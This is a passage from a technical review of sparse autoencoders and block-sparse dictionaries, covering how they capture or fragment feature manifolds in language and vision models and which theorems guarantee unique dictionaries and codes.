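$$\text{distance}(P, \mathcal{M}_1) \;\ge\; \min_{m_2 \in \mathcal{M}_2} \|m_2\| - \varepsilon$$

The proof starts with a landmark close to the joint shape, which equals $m_1 + m_2$ plus an error of at most $\varepsilon$. No point on $\mathcal{M}_1$ has a component in the second subspace, so the landmark's $m_2$ part keeps it away from $\mathcal{M}_1$. For two circles of radius 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every landmark is at least 0.9 from both circles.

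Each landmark therefore represents a combination, such as "Tuesday and 30 degrees", much like a composed latent for "blue square". As with composed latents, the number of combinations multiplies, so marking eight positions on each of two circles takes 64 landmarks, compared with 16 latents if each circle has its own. In the planted mixtures, the four active manifolds can also be chosen from the 48 in 194,580 ways, and each choice has its own joint shape.

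Averaging landmarks does not solve this, because it averages the positions on both manifolds at once. The average of two points on a circle lies on the straight line between them, inside the circle.

The lemma assumes that both manifolds are present in every input. If the second is sometimes absent, some landmarks can lie on the first alone. The lemma also shows only that adding directions makes it possible to separate the manifolds, not that an ordinary SAE will do so. SAEs trained on the colour-and-shape data could also have separated the features, but they often learned combinations instead.

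On Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance in the activations, while the ordinary SAEs explained between 84% and 96%. This fits the lemma, but other differences between the designs could also explain the gap.

### Grouping latents by how they fire

If an SAE spreads a manifold over many latents, researchers have to work out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping latents with similar decoder directions. But this method can miss latents that belong together, because latents that capture a manifold may be perpendicular to one another, and latents that tile opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Grouping latents by how often they fire together can wrongly combine separate features, because their latents also fire together if the features are correlated.

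Bhalla and colleagues use an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It ignores how strongly a latent fires and sets $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is on and $s_i = -1$ if it is off. The probability of a whole firing pattern is

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires, and the *couplings* $J_{ij}$ describe how pairs of latents affect each other. Neuroscientists have used the same model for neurons, and *Ising models for networks of real neurons* finds that it describes the joint firing of 40 neurons very well.

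The couplings are easier to interpret as odds. If the state of every other latent is known, the log-odds that latent $i$ is on are

$$2\Big(h_i + \sum_{j \ne i} J_{ij}\, s_j\Big)$$

so switching latent $j$ from off to on adds $4J_{ij}$. A coupling of 0.25 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A coupling of zero means that latent $j$ provides no further information about latent $i$ once the others are known.

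The Ising model can remove indirect associations between latents. Suppose one latent fires on medical text and two others on unrelated medical topics. The two topic latents fire together more often than chance, but only because both tend to fire in medical text. The medical-text latent can account for this in the model, so the coupling between the topic latents can be zero. If the dictionary has no latent for medical text, the association between the topics looks direct. Two features that are directly correlated would also get a nonzero coupling, even if they belong to different manifolds. The planted mixtures don't test either case, because the team chose the active manifolds independently of any topic and of each other.

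The signs of the couplings indicate how a group of latents represents a manifold:

| | Size of group | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the embedding dimension | Mostly positive, because the latents fire together |
| Shattering | Much larger | Mostly negative, because the latents exclude one another |
| Dilution | Much larger | Mixed |

Bhalla and colleagues average the signs of the couplings over all pairs in the group, which gives a number between −1 and 1. This average can misclassify the simplest case of capture. If four latents span a circle, one at each end of each axis, the two latents on the same axis never fire together. Two of the six pairs then have negative couplings, so the average is at most 0.33, which suggests dilution. One would need the size of the group to tell capture from dilution.

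The method finds groups automatically by searching for sets of latents with strong couplings of either sign. It then checks whether the latents' values in each set vary mainly along a few dimensions, as they should if the set represents a manifold. On the planted mixtures, the groups it found reproduced the shapes of all eight kinds of manifold. The groups were less distinct at the smallest budgets, where manifolds shared latents. At large budgets, the method split single manifolds into several groups.

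### Dilution in Llama

For the language-model tests, Bhalla and colleagues trained L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. All but the L1 SAEs had target budgets of 64, 128 or 256. The team analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

The manifolds were found by giving the model sets of similar prompts, such as "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different temperatures. Temperatures and ages lay along a line, weekdays around a circle, years along a helix, and colours on a bowl-shaped surface with hue going around it. Moving an activation from one average position to the next gradually changed the model's output, such as its description of the temperature. The model's output therefore depends on at least some of these shapes.

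No SAE design captured the manifolds compactly. Averaged over the manifolds and SAEs, variance explained kept rising as the team added latents, and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the embedding dimension. Because latent values can't be negative, a few extra latents would be expected, but the gap was larger than that.

The score is less exact here than on planted data, because nobody knows a manifold's own contribution to a Llama activation. The prompts can also vary in other ways. For example, the weekday prompts had the form "It's {time} on {day}", so some of the extra latents may encode the time instead of the day.

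Individual latents illustrate the overlap. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article by the same researchers, describes a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that fires at one end of the temperature line and another, for extreme heat, that fires at the other end. Both labels are accurate, but neither indicates that the latents belong to a single scale.

Most SAEs represented years with some latents that each fired on years with the same last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues treat this as tiling. But a latent that fires every ten years does not cover a single region of the helix, and "decade" and "last digit" look more like two separate features that combine, as colour and shape do. Ten latents for the digits and ten for the decades could identify every year in a century, whereas tiling it year by year would take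 a hundred.

On the weekday circle, different latents were strongest in the regions around different days. The boundaries between these regions were angular in TopK SAEs and straight in L1 SAEs, as Hindupur and colleagues predict. Dividing the circle by day may not be a mistake, though, because Gupta and colleagues found evidence that the model treats the weekdays as seven separate states.

The evidence for fragmentation is stronger for temperature and colour, which vary more continuously. In the colour plots, single latents responded to several separate parts of the hue range instead of one stretch.

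### Recovering Llama's manifolds from groups of latents

Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring whether two latents belong together, using the three best latents for each of three manifolds: colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent fires given that the other does) separated the three groups most clearly. Similarity between decoder directions and correlation between latent values did not separate them as clearly.

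Nine latents are a small sample, and the three best latents for a manifold may be far apart on it. Decoder similarity works better when a chain of close neighbours connects the latents, which may be why Engels and colleagues succeeded with it. Conditional co-activation did about as well as the Ising model, so the test doesn't show that the more complicated method is needed.

They then applied the full method to a BatchTopK SAE with a budget of 64. Without using labels, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one they had not looked for, which seems to represent how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. They tested whether changing temperature, colour and several other known manifolds affects the model's output, but report no such test for this one.

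The team calls the method a workaround because many latents have *mixed selectivity*, meaning that they respond to more than one thing. A latent that helps represent both colour and temperature is coupled to both groups. Grouping can't separate its two roles, so assigning it to either group distorts the result. Goodfire therefore doesn't consider regrouping the latents of a finished SAE the most efficient approach, and is developing new architectures designed to find manifolds directly.

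## Dictionaries whose units are groups of directions

A *block featurizer* learns small groups of directions, called *blocks*, during training instead of regrouping latents afterward. It switches each block on or off as a unit. A block with two directions can represent every point on a circle, so the circle needs only one active block.

### One active unit for a circle

*Structuring Sparsity* tests three designs. In the simplest, each block $g$ has $b$ perpendicular directions of length one, the columns of a matrix $D_g$. Apart from a learned overall scale, the dictionary processes an activation $x$ in three steps:

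1. **Encode.** Project the activation onto every block, $z_g = D_g^\top x$. This gives $b$ coordinates per block, which can be positive or negative.
2. **Select.** Compute the length $\|z_g\|$ of each block's coordinates, keep the $k$ blocks with the greatest length and set the others to zero.
3. **Decode.** Add up the contributions of the selected blocks, $\hat x = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g$.

If a block's two directions span the plane of a circle of radius 1, its coordinates are $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, whose length is 1 at every angle. So the length indicates that the circle is present, and the coordinates give the position on it. The coordinates have to be signed, because applying a ReLU to each one would leave only a quarter of the circle intact.

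The second design learns a separate encoder. The third also replaces the fixed number of blocks with a penalty on the sum of their lengths.

The table compares the cost of the circle in an ordinary ("flat") dictionary and a block dictionary.

| Dictionary | Directions | Active units | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, one latent at each end of each axis | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Flat, nearest of 8 latents | 8 | 1 | 0.050 |
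| Flat, nearest of 24 latents | 24 | 1 | 0.006 |
| One block | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The block also removes the incentive for tiling that an L1 penalty creates. In a flat dictionary, extra latents keep lowering the average L1 on the circle towards 1. With a block of two directions, the sum of block lengths is already 1, so adding more directions would not lower it.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the comparison to features with more dimensions. Suppose a feature of strength $t$ fills at least a patch of a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and a flat dictionary may use at most $k < d$ latents for it. To keep the error below a small $\varepsilon$, the dictionary needs at least

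$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

directions, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one active latent, halving the permitted error doubles this minimum. For a six-dimensional feature with two active latents, it quadruples it. Once $k$ reaches $d$, $d$ directions are enough if latent values can be negative.

### Recovery of planted shapes

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) planted 128 features in 128 dimensions, half of them line segments and half curved shapes such as circles, helices and tori. Each input was the sum of points from four features. The block dictionary had 256 blocks of three directions each and used four blocks per input, which matched the data closely.

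They compared it with a TopK SAE that had about the same number of parameters and could use as many active latents as the block dictionary had active coordinates, which is twelve. They also grouped the SAE's latents after training, using two methods based on firing statistics. In one version of the data the features occurred independently, and in the other some tended to occur together. The table gives the average share of each feature's variance recovered, $R^2$:

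| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, raw latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The raw SAE score of 0.36 is less damning than it looks. Jerpelea and Ananthram matched each feature to the one block whose firing correlated with it most, and compared that block's output with the feature's true contribution. They describe no separate procedure for raw latents, so the SAE presumably had to recover each feature with one latent. A single latent can't do this for most of these shapes. If the shapes are centred on zero, the highest possible scores are:

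| Shape | One non-negative latent | One signed latent |
|---|---|---|
| Segment | 0.5 | 1 |
| Circle | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Sphere | 0.17 | 0.33 |

If all the curved shapes were circles or spheres, the average over the whole dataset would be at most about 0.33 to 0.38 with non-negative latents, or 0.67 to 0.75 with signed ones. Elongated shapes allow somewhat higher averages. So an SAE with non-negative latents would have been close to its maximum at 0.36, and even a perfect set of signed latents would probably have scored below the blocks. The grouped latents are a fairer comparison, and on independent data the better grouping method scored within 0.12 of the blocks.

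*Structuring Sparsity* tests its SAE under more favorable conditions on a similar set of shapes. The SAE's latents can be negative, and the score uses the best-fitting latents, one for each dimension of the feature, so two latents could recover a circle perfectly. The SAE still scored only 0.53, and its reconstructions of the curved shapes broke into thin pieces. The three block designs scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 that the true subspaces allow.

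These block scores are well above Jerpelea and Ananthram's 0.77. One possible reason is that *Structuring Sparsity* reports each method at its best setting in a sweep, while Jerpelea and Ananthram used one main setting.

*Structuring Sparsity* also tests two other dictionaries with multi-dimensional units and finds that changes towards block sparsity improve both. SMixAE passes activations through small groups of rectified units. Its score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 with signed values and the block selection rule. MFA, a mixture of factor analysers, scored 0.38. It treats each activation as coming from one local region and averages over regions when the region is uncertain, so, like a dictionary of landmarks, it can't represent a sum of two features. Selecting several of its learned subspaces and adding their contributions raised the score to 0.88. The paper calls this a heuristic because it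 drops the model's assumption of one region per activation.

### Why correlated features confuse grouping after training

A method that groups latents by how often they fire together can put latents for different features in the same group if those features are correlated. Suppose two planted circles, A and B, each occur on 4% of inputs, and an SAE has four latents for each circle, called north, south, east and west. When A's east latent is on, A's north latent is on half the time and A's west latent is never on. If the circles are independent, B's north latent is on 2% of that time. If B occurs on 80% of the inputs where A occurs, this rises to 40%, and the method would link A's east latent more strongly to B's north latent than to A's west latent.

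Partial correlation accounts for the other latents, as the Ising couplings do, which probably explains why it lost only 0.06 while ValuePCA lost 0.19. Jerpelea and Ananthram don't report how strong their planted correlations were, so these losses don't indicate how much grouping would worsen in a language model.

A block dictionary learns its groups from reconstruction rather than from firing statistics, and its score did not change. But this test had two blocks per feature and as many active blocks as active features. Ordinary SAEs with enough latents also recover correlated pairs of simple features perfectly, and they begin to merge the features when latents are scarce. None of the results on planted features in these three works comes from a dictionary with fewer blocks than features, so they do not test the most likely failure.

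The calculation for a single merged latent suggests that a dictionary with too few blocks would also mix features. With tied weights and no bias, the best single block of $b$ directions spans the top $b$ eigenvectors of the second-moment matrix. If the features that occur together span more than $b$ dimensions, these eigenvectors are generally mixtures of them.

### When a single block is provably best

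Dalili and Mahdavi's design, SASA, adds a penalty on the number and strength of the dimensions that each block uses. If $E_g$ is a block's encoder, the training objective is

$$\text{mean}\,\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_g \|D_g E_g\|_*$$

The *nuclear norm* $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the block transmits each independent direction.

They prove that this objective favours one block per feature under idealised conditions. The data contain a single feature, spread uniformly over a full sphere of radius $t$ in $d \ge 2$ dimensions. Each block has at least $d$ directions, only one block may be active, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and $t^2/d$. Every dictionary that minimises the loss then uses the same block for almost every input, and that block's reconstruction covers exactly the feature's subspace.

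A circle of radius 1 with $\lambda = 0.1$ shows why. The best block reconstructs the circle at 90% of its size, which gives a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of $0.1 \times 1.8 = 0.18$, for a total of 0.19. If two blocks each covered half of the circle, also at 90% of its size, each would still need two dimensions, because half a circle varies in two directions. The penalty would double to 0.36 and the total would rise to 0.37. Without the penalty, the loss would not favour either arrangement, because two blocks could reconstruct the circle as well as one.

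The theorem covers circles and hollow spheres of fixed strength, but not helices, tori or segments. It describes the best possible dictionary but does not show that training finds it. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof also does not cover several simultaneous features, because the encoder would then have to select the right blocks from their sum.

They did test such sums, with four active features out of 256. The features had between 1 and 16 dimensions in a 768-dimensional space. For the TopK SAE, the table gives the number of latents that account for 90% of the activity in a feature's subspace. For SASA, it gives the number of blocks needed to span 90% of that subspace. Brackets show the share of variance explained.

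| Dictionary | 1-dimensional feature | 4-dimensional | 16-dimensional |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 64 active latents | 2.0 (99.5%) | 8.1 (98.1%) | 31.8 (92.6%) |
| TopK, 32 active latents | 2.0 (99.6%) | 8.0 (98.5%) | 646.8 (47.1%) |
| SASA, 4 active blocks of 16 | 1.0 (97.8%) | 1.0 (98.9%) | 1.2 (95.6%) |
| SASA, 4 active blocks of 8 | 1.0 (91.6%) | 1.0 (96.0%) | 2.1 (83.0%) |

With 64 active latents, the SAE used about two latents per dimension, one at each end of each axis. This is the simple solution, and it does not tile the features. If the planted dimensions are spread evenly from 1 to 16, four features together have 34 dimensions on average, slightly more than 32 active latents can cover. With 32, the largest features split across hundreds of latents, as expected from the covering bound. Blocks therefore helped most where the flat dictionary had too few active latents, but they reconstructed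 the one-dimensional features slightly worse.

### Choosing the size of a block

Reconstruction error can't determine the right block size, because larger blocks almost always reconstruct better. *Structuring Sparsity* instead counts the bits needed to transmit an activation at a fixed accuracy. The count includes which units are active, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary itself. Blocks save the most bits on identifying the active units. It takes about 86 bits to specify 12 active latents out of 768, but about 27 for 4 active blocks out of 256.

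On the vision model DINOv3, the tied design gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions. The design with a separate encoder did best with one to three, so single directions sometimes did at least as well as larger blocks. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used about three on average, by a measure that gives little weight to weak directions. Description length changes little near the best block sizes, and the paper treats the general preference for small blocks as more reliable than any exact size.

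An average also hides differences between features. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to allow for these by mixing one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks, but all four of their selection methods failed. When they selected blocks by length, three-dimensional blocks were selected too often, since more coordinates usually give a greater length. When they divided by the expected length, one-dimensional blocks were selected too often. They calculated that a correct assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than equal-sized blocks, but training did not reach it. Once a feature was in a block of the wrong size, moving it would have raised the loss for a long time before lowering it.

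SASA's nuclear-norm penalty is meant to let large blocks shrink to fit their features. It worked only partly in a test with blocks of width 10 and planted features of one to eight dimensions. Blocks matched to one-dimensional features used 7.1 dimensions without the penalty and 4.2 with it. The extra dimensions presumably carried parts of other features.

Block size involves a trade-off in language models too. In one set of Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 dictionaries, with 30 active coordinates, reducing the block size from six to two lowered absorption of first-letter features from 14.9% to 7.7%. The same change raised absorption for families such as weekdays and colours from 7.9% to 19.3%.

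### Blocks that split or merge features

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten block dictionaries that differed only in their random starting point. Line segments, spheres, helices and tori nearly always had one good block. Other shapes had one in some runs, but in other runs they needed two blocks or had no good reconstruction even with eight. This variation occurred on independent data, so correlation did not cause it. Every feature had a single good block in at least one run, so every shape could be recovered.

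Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not stop the splitting. Raising the number of active blocks from four to eight made it worse, until every feature was split, much as setting L0 above its true value damages ordinary latents. The two blocks of a split feature usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of its subspace, rather than different regions of the shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that these pairs first converged on the same feature and then moved apart during training, but they could not fully explain why.

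Their remedy, *Tournament Top-K*, stops two similar blocks from being active on the same input. It goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any that overlaps too much with one already selected. If a pair later becomes very similar, the block that has won more often keeps the feature permanently. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. However, the planted subspaces had random orientations. In a language model, related features may have similar directions and occur together, and the rule could then suppress a feature that is present.

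A two-dimensional block can also merge two simple features and represent both exactly even when their strengths vary independently, which a single latent can't do. Merging them saves one active unit whenever both occur. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three line segments in one three-dimensional block.

They found a related problem in a block *crosscoder*, here a dictionary shared by two models. It often put a feature unique to the first model in the same block as a feature unique to the second. Each model's decoder could use different coordinates of the block, so the two features remained independent. Reserving some blocks for each model made such collisions much rarer on planted data.

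A hierarchy should also encourage merging, although none of these planted tests includes one. If a parent and child are perpendicular, one-dimensional features, separate blocks need two active units when both are present, while a shared two-dimensional block needs only one and makes no error. SASA's penalty doesn't prevent this, because two dimensions transmitted at equal strength have the same nuclear norm in one block as in two. Merging would avoid absorption, in which the parent disappears when the child is present, but neither feature would have its own unit.

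Features that share a block are difficult to separate because the block's axes are arbitrary. Rotating them changes neither the length of the block's activation vector nor its reconstruction. *Structuring Sparsity* uses principal component analysis to choose axes for display. If a block contained two equally common, equally strong features that tend to occur together, the first principal axis would point halfway between them, in the same direction as a composed latent.

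One block in Dalili and Mahdavi's dictionary for GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of the block's six-dimensional space. The block could represent one feature for time or several merged features, and its geometry alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Beyond data that match the model

The planted data in all these tests are sums of points from low-dimensional subspaces, as block dictionaries assume. *Structuring Sparsity* uses this assumption explicitly, deriving its penalty on active blocks as the best estimate for such data. High recovery therefore shows that training can work when the assumption holds. The paper says that applying blocks directly to language would probably be a mismatch.

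Dalili and Mahdavi's main GPT-2 comparison gives mixed support for using blocks. With 120 active coordinates, SASA had a first-letter absorption rate of 11.3%, compared with 21.7% for a TopK SAE. With 60, a BatchTopK SAE did slightly better than SASA. Matryoshka SAEs had more first-letter absorption than TopK at every setting here. Bussmann and colleagues found that they had less than BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2b, so these rankings may not carry over between models or training methods. The first-letter test also scores individual coordinates, whose axes are largely arbitrary within a SASA block.

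A test of concept families avoids that problem by scoring whole blocks. A classifier had to identify which member of a family was present, such as which weekday, from either one six-dimensional SASA block or up to six SAE latents. It was right 86% of the time with SASA and 69% with the best SAE. SASA preserved the language model's predictions slightly less well, and written explanations were less accurate predictors of when its blocks would fire than of when SAE latents would.

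Vision models provide the clearest example of a block that unites a tiled feature. In InceptionV1, separate neurons and SAE latents respond to curves at different orientations, while one block of up to 16 dimensions in *Structuring Sparsity* responds to all of them. A plain circle accounts for 59% of the block's variation with orientation, and components that repeat two and three times per turn account for another 18% and 12%. These higher-frequency components survived a comparison with matched noise, so they appear to come from the network. But a 16-dimensional block could also span the outputs of ten separate curve detectors, so the result doesn't establish whether the network represents orientation as a continuum or as a set of distinct states.

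## When the data do not determine the units

A dictionary can differ from the planted features for two reasons. Sometimes the data determine the features, but the training loss is lower for a wrong dictionary. Merging at a low L0 is an example, because the same SAE recovers the features once its L0 is high enough. In other cases, several dictionaries fit the data equally well, and neither more data nor better training can show which one the experimenter planted. Some theorems from signal processing, most of them older than SAEs, help tell these cases apart.

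### When an activation has only one sparse code

Suppose the dictionary is already known, and the task is only to find which latents should be active. If two different codes produce the same activation, their difference decodes to zero. When each code has at most $k$ active latents, the difference involves at most $2k$ of them. Codes are therefore unique if no set of $2k$ or fewer directions is *linearly dependent*, meaning that some weighted sum of them cancels to zero. The *spark* of a dictionary is the size of its smallest dependent set, so the condition is

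$$\text{spark}(D) > 2k$$

Suppose a dictionary has three directions in a plane, $A = (1, 0)$, $B = (0, 1)$ and $C = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. Any two of them are linearly independent, but the three together are dependent because $A + B - \sqrt2\,C = 0$. The spark is therefore 3, so codes with one active latent are unique and codes with two are not. For example, the point $(2, 1)$ can be written as either $2A + B$ or $A + \sqrt2\,C$. $C$ is a composed latent for $A$ and $B$, and any dictionary that contains a composed latent alongside its two parts has this ambiguity.

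Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, point out that checking the spark condition is NP-hard. A simpler test uses the coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between two directions. *Double-Layer Compressive Sensing Based Efficient DOA Estimation in WSAN*, a paper on locating signal sources, gives the standard version:

$$k < \frac12\left(1 + \frac1\mu\right)$$

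In the example, $\mu$ is 0.71, which guarantees uniqueness only when one latent is active. A composed latent can also be much closer to one of its parts. One that combines $A$ at strength 1 with $B$ at strength 0.2 has a cosine of 0.98 with $A$.

The coherence test is very conservative. *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* gives a lower bound of $\sqrt{(N-D)/(D(N-1))}$ on the coherence of $N$ directions in $D$ dimensions. For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions this is 0.033, so the test can never guarantee uniqueness for more than 15 active latents. For random directions, the limit is about three. Yet 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions almost certainly have a spark of 769, which makes codes with up to 384 active latents unique. However, spark does not account for noise, and codes that dense would change greatly with small errors in the activation. The *restricted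 isometry property*, which does allow for noise, requires decoding to roughly preserve the length of every sparse code.

### When the dictionary is unique too

An SAE also has to learn the dictionary, which requires varied data as well as distinct directions. If only one planted feature is active at a time, every activation lies on one of $N$ lines, and those lines are the feature directions. If two are active, inputs with features $A$ and $B$ fill a plane, and inputs with $A$ and $C$ fill another. The two planes meet only along $A$, so their intersection gives $A$'s direction.

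Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, turn this idea into a theorem. Suppose the planted directions satisfy the spark condition, and every combination of $k$ features occurs at least $k+1$ times with random strengths. Then, with probability one, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs every input exactly with at most $k$ active latents matches the planted one except for the order and scale of its latents. Eighteen inputs are enough when two of four features are active at a time, but the theorem requires about $10^{98}$ when 40 of 4,096 are active.

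Garfinkle and Hillar show that the data need not contain every combination of features. Their main requirement is that, for each feature, the combinations containing it have no other feature in common. Six features can meet it with only six pairs: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on round to 6 and 1. Feature 2 appears with 1 and with 3, and the planes spanned by those two pairs intersect only along feature 2's direction. The theorem also requires each feature to belong to the same number of combinations, and each combination to occur many times with varied strengths.

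Under these conditions, the dictionary can be unique even when its codes are not. In one of their examples, the sixth planted direction is the sum of the first, third and fifth. The dictionary's spark is therefore 4, which is too low to guarantee unique codes with two active features, but the six pairs still determine all six directions.

The same theorem covers data on colours and shapes, which the richness condition of Peng and colleagues excluded. "Blue" occurs with every shape, so the combinations that contain it have only "blue" in common. If strengths vary independently and the directions are distinct enough, the data determine the individual colours and shapes even though no object has two colours. The four planted features of Anders and colleagues would meet the theorem's conditions if each had its own dimension, but they lie in antipodal pairs in a plane, which reduces the spark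 to 2.

This guarantee weakens quickly as the dictionary gets wider. Some limit on width is unavoidable, since a dictionary with one latent per input can fit any data. For a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, Garfinkle and Hillar's formula guarantees recovery of all 200 features with 200 latents, at least 101 with 201, at least two with 202, and none with more. Wider dictionaries may still recover the features.

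### Which condition each structure breaks

The table applies these conditions to the planted structures that have caused trouble for SAEs.

| Structure | Condition it breaks | What the data still determine |
|---|---|---|
| Two features always together, strengths in a fixed ratio | No combination isolates either; strengths don't vary | One composed direction |
| Two features always together, independent strengths | No combination isolates either | Their plane |
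| A child that fires only with its parent | No combination isolates the child | The parent, if it also occurs alone, and the plane of both |
| A circle | Its two coordinates vary together | Its plane |
| A composed latent alongside its parts | Spark | The activation, but not which latents produced it |
| Exclusive features in opposite directions | Spark | Their line, with the sign separating them |

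Reconstruction error cannot separate a feature from one that always accompanies it. When a child feature occurs only with its parent, separate latents and absorption can reconstruct the data equally well, so the sparsity penalty determines which one the dictionary learns.

Non-negative strengths can narrow the choice. Suppose the strengths of the parent and child vary independently, all the way down to zero. Inputs with both features then fill the region between the two directions, and one edge of that region lies along the child's direction. A child latent tilted towards the parent could not reconstruct inputs near that edge without a negative value on the parent latent. This constraint only helps if such inputs occur, and in SynthSAEBench-16k, strengths vary so little that almost no inputs lie near the edges.

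When two features have independent, non-Gaussian strengths, that independence can identify their axes even if the features always occur together. But a circle with uniformly distributed angles looks the same after any rotation, so no statistic of the data can single out one pair of axes. The axes inside a block are arbitrary in the same way.

### Results for sparse autoencoders

The classical theorems describe every dictionary that fits the data, whatever method finds it. An SAE adds a restricted encoder and a particular loss, so it can fail to find the right dictionary even when only one fits the data.

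Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE with enough latents can fully recover the planted features as the probability that a feature fires approaches zero. If the SAE has exactly one latent per feature, this solution is the only optimum, apart from the order of the latents. In this limit, almost every input with any active features has only one, so the inputs lie on separate lines, which is the easy case.

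The theorem's assumptions are strong. Features must fire independently and equally often, so it doesn't apply to correlated features. The SAE must have tied weights, no biases and no sparsity penalty. No two planted directions may have a positive cosine. A space of $D$ dimensions has room for at most $2D$ such directions, which rules out a dataset as crowded as SynthSAEBench-16k.

Cui and colleagues argue that SAEs generally fail on less sparse data. In one example, three planted directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Their strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the SAE's latents are 0.3, 0 and 0.

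This example combines both kinds of failure. Subtracting 0.3 from every strength gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which produce the same activation because the three directions add up to zero. No method could tell from that activation which set of strengths the experimenter used. But the SAE finds neither set, even though the second is the only non-negative code with at most two active latents.

A simple encoder cannot return that sparser code on every input. The latent for a given direction would have to be active across 240 degrees, everywhere except the 120-degree sector between the other two directions. A ReLU latent without a bias is active across only 180 degrees, and adding a bias can't fix this for inputs of every strength.

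The *amortisation gap* is the difference between the codes that an encoder computes in one pass and the best codes available for the same dictionary. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear encoder followed by a simple nonlinearity cannot close this gap if there are more features than dimensions and any combination of up to $k \ge 2$ features can occur. This holds even when the feature directions satisfy the restricted isometry property, so that a better method could find the right codes. An SAE may still do well on a narrower range of inputs. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap disappears only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough.

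In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) measured how much the encoder matters. Their planted data had 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active features whose strengths could be positive or negative. They trained SAEs with signed latents several times from different starting points, then matched the latents between pairs of runs. The average cosine between the two dictionaries was 0.94, but the sets of active latents overlapped by only 49% (the number shared divided by the number active in either). Orthogonal matching pursuit, applied to the same dictionaries, raised the overlap to 91%. An SAE whose encoder refined its codes over five steps, trained with a penalty that encouraged well-separated directions, reached 99.7%. So the planted data did determine the codes, but the simple encoder missed many of them.

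An ordinary TopK SAE did much worse, with a cosine of 0.61 between runs. The comparison is uneven because the SAE's latents could not be negative, so it needed two latents for each planted feature, one per sign, but had only one.

### Agreement between runs is not recovery

Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and codes. They chose this definition because researchers can test agreement, but not recovery, on a language model. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient for recovering a unique truth. For example, all five SAEs that Anders and colleagues trained on equal-strength data learned composed latents.

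Two SAEs can be proved to nearly agree under four conditions: both reconstruct the data accurately, the latents active on any two inputs have sufficiently distinct directions, latent strengths vary enough, and latents occur in enough different combinations. As the reconstruction error approaches zero, so does the disagreement. The condition on varied strengths replaces an earlier one that was found to be too weak when the proof was checked with Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics.

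The condition on combinations resembles Garfinkle and Hillar's. For every latent, two random inputs must sometimes have that latent and no other in common. For every pair of latents, two random inputs must sometimes have no latents in common, with one input containing the first latent and the other containing the second. A strict hierarchy violates both requirements, because every input that contains the child also contains the parent. But the requirements apply to the SAE's learned latents, not the planted features. If an SAE has absorbed a parent into its child latent, the two latents no longer form a hierarchy.

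Nelson and colleagues also prove that two encoders with the same dictionary can produce different codes. Their construction includes two perpendicular directions, $A$ and $B$, and a slightly tilted copy of each, such as $A + 0.2B$ and $B + 0.2A$, scaled to length one. The point $A + B$ then has two exact codes with two active latents. One uses $A$ and $B$ at strength 1, and the other uses the tilted copies at strength 0.85. Two encoders could use different codes and still give the same reconstruction. The dictionary is contrived because all its directions lie in a space of only $k$ dimensions. The theorem therefore shows that the problem can occur, but not that trained SAEs have it.

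### What ordering can settle

Even when the data determine a unique dictionary, they do not determine the order of its latents. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) set the order by extending the Matryoshka design until every latent forms its own level. They train the SAE to reconstruct each activation from the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on, which rewards putting the most useful latents first. They state that the best such dictionary recovers every planted feature in order of frequency if the data are noiseless, feature strengths are non-negative, the encoder has unlimited power and the spark is more than twice the number of active features.

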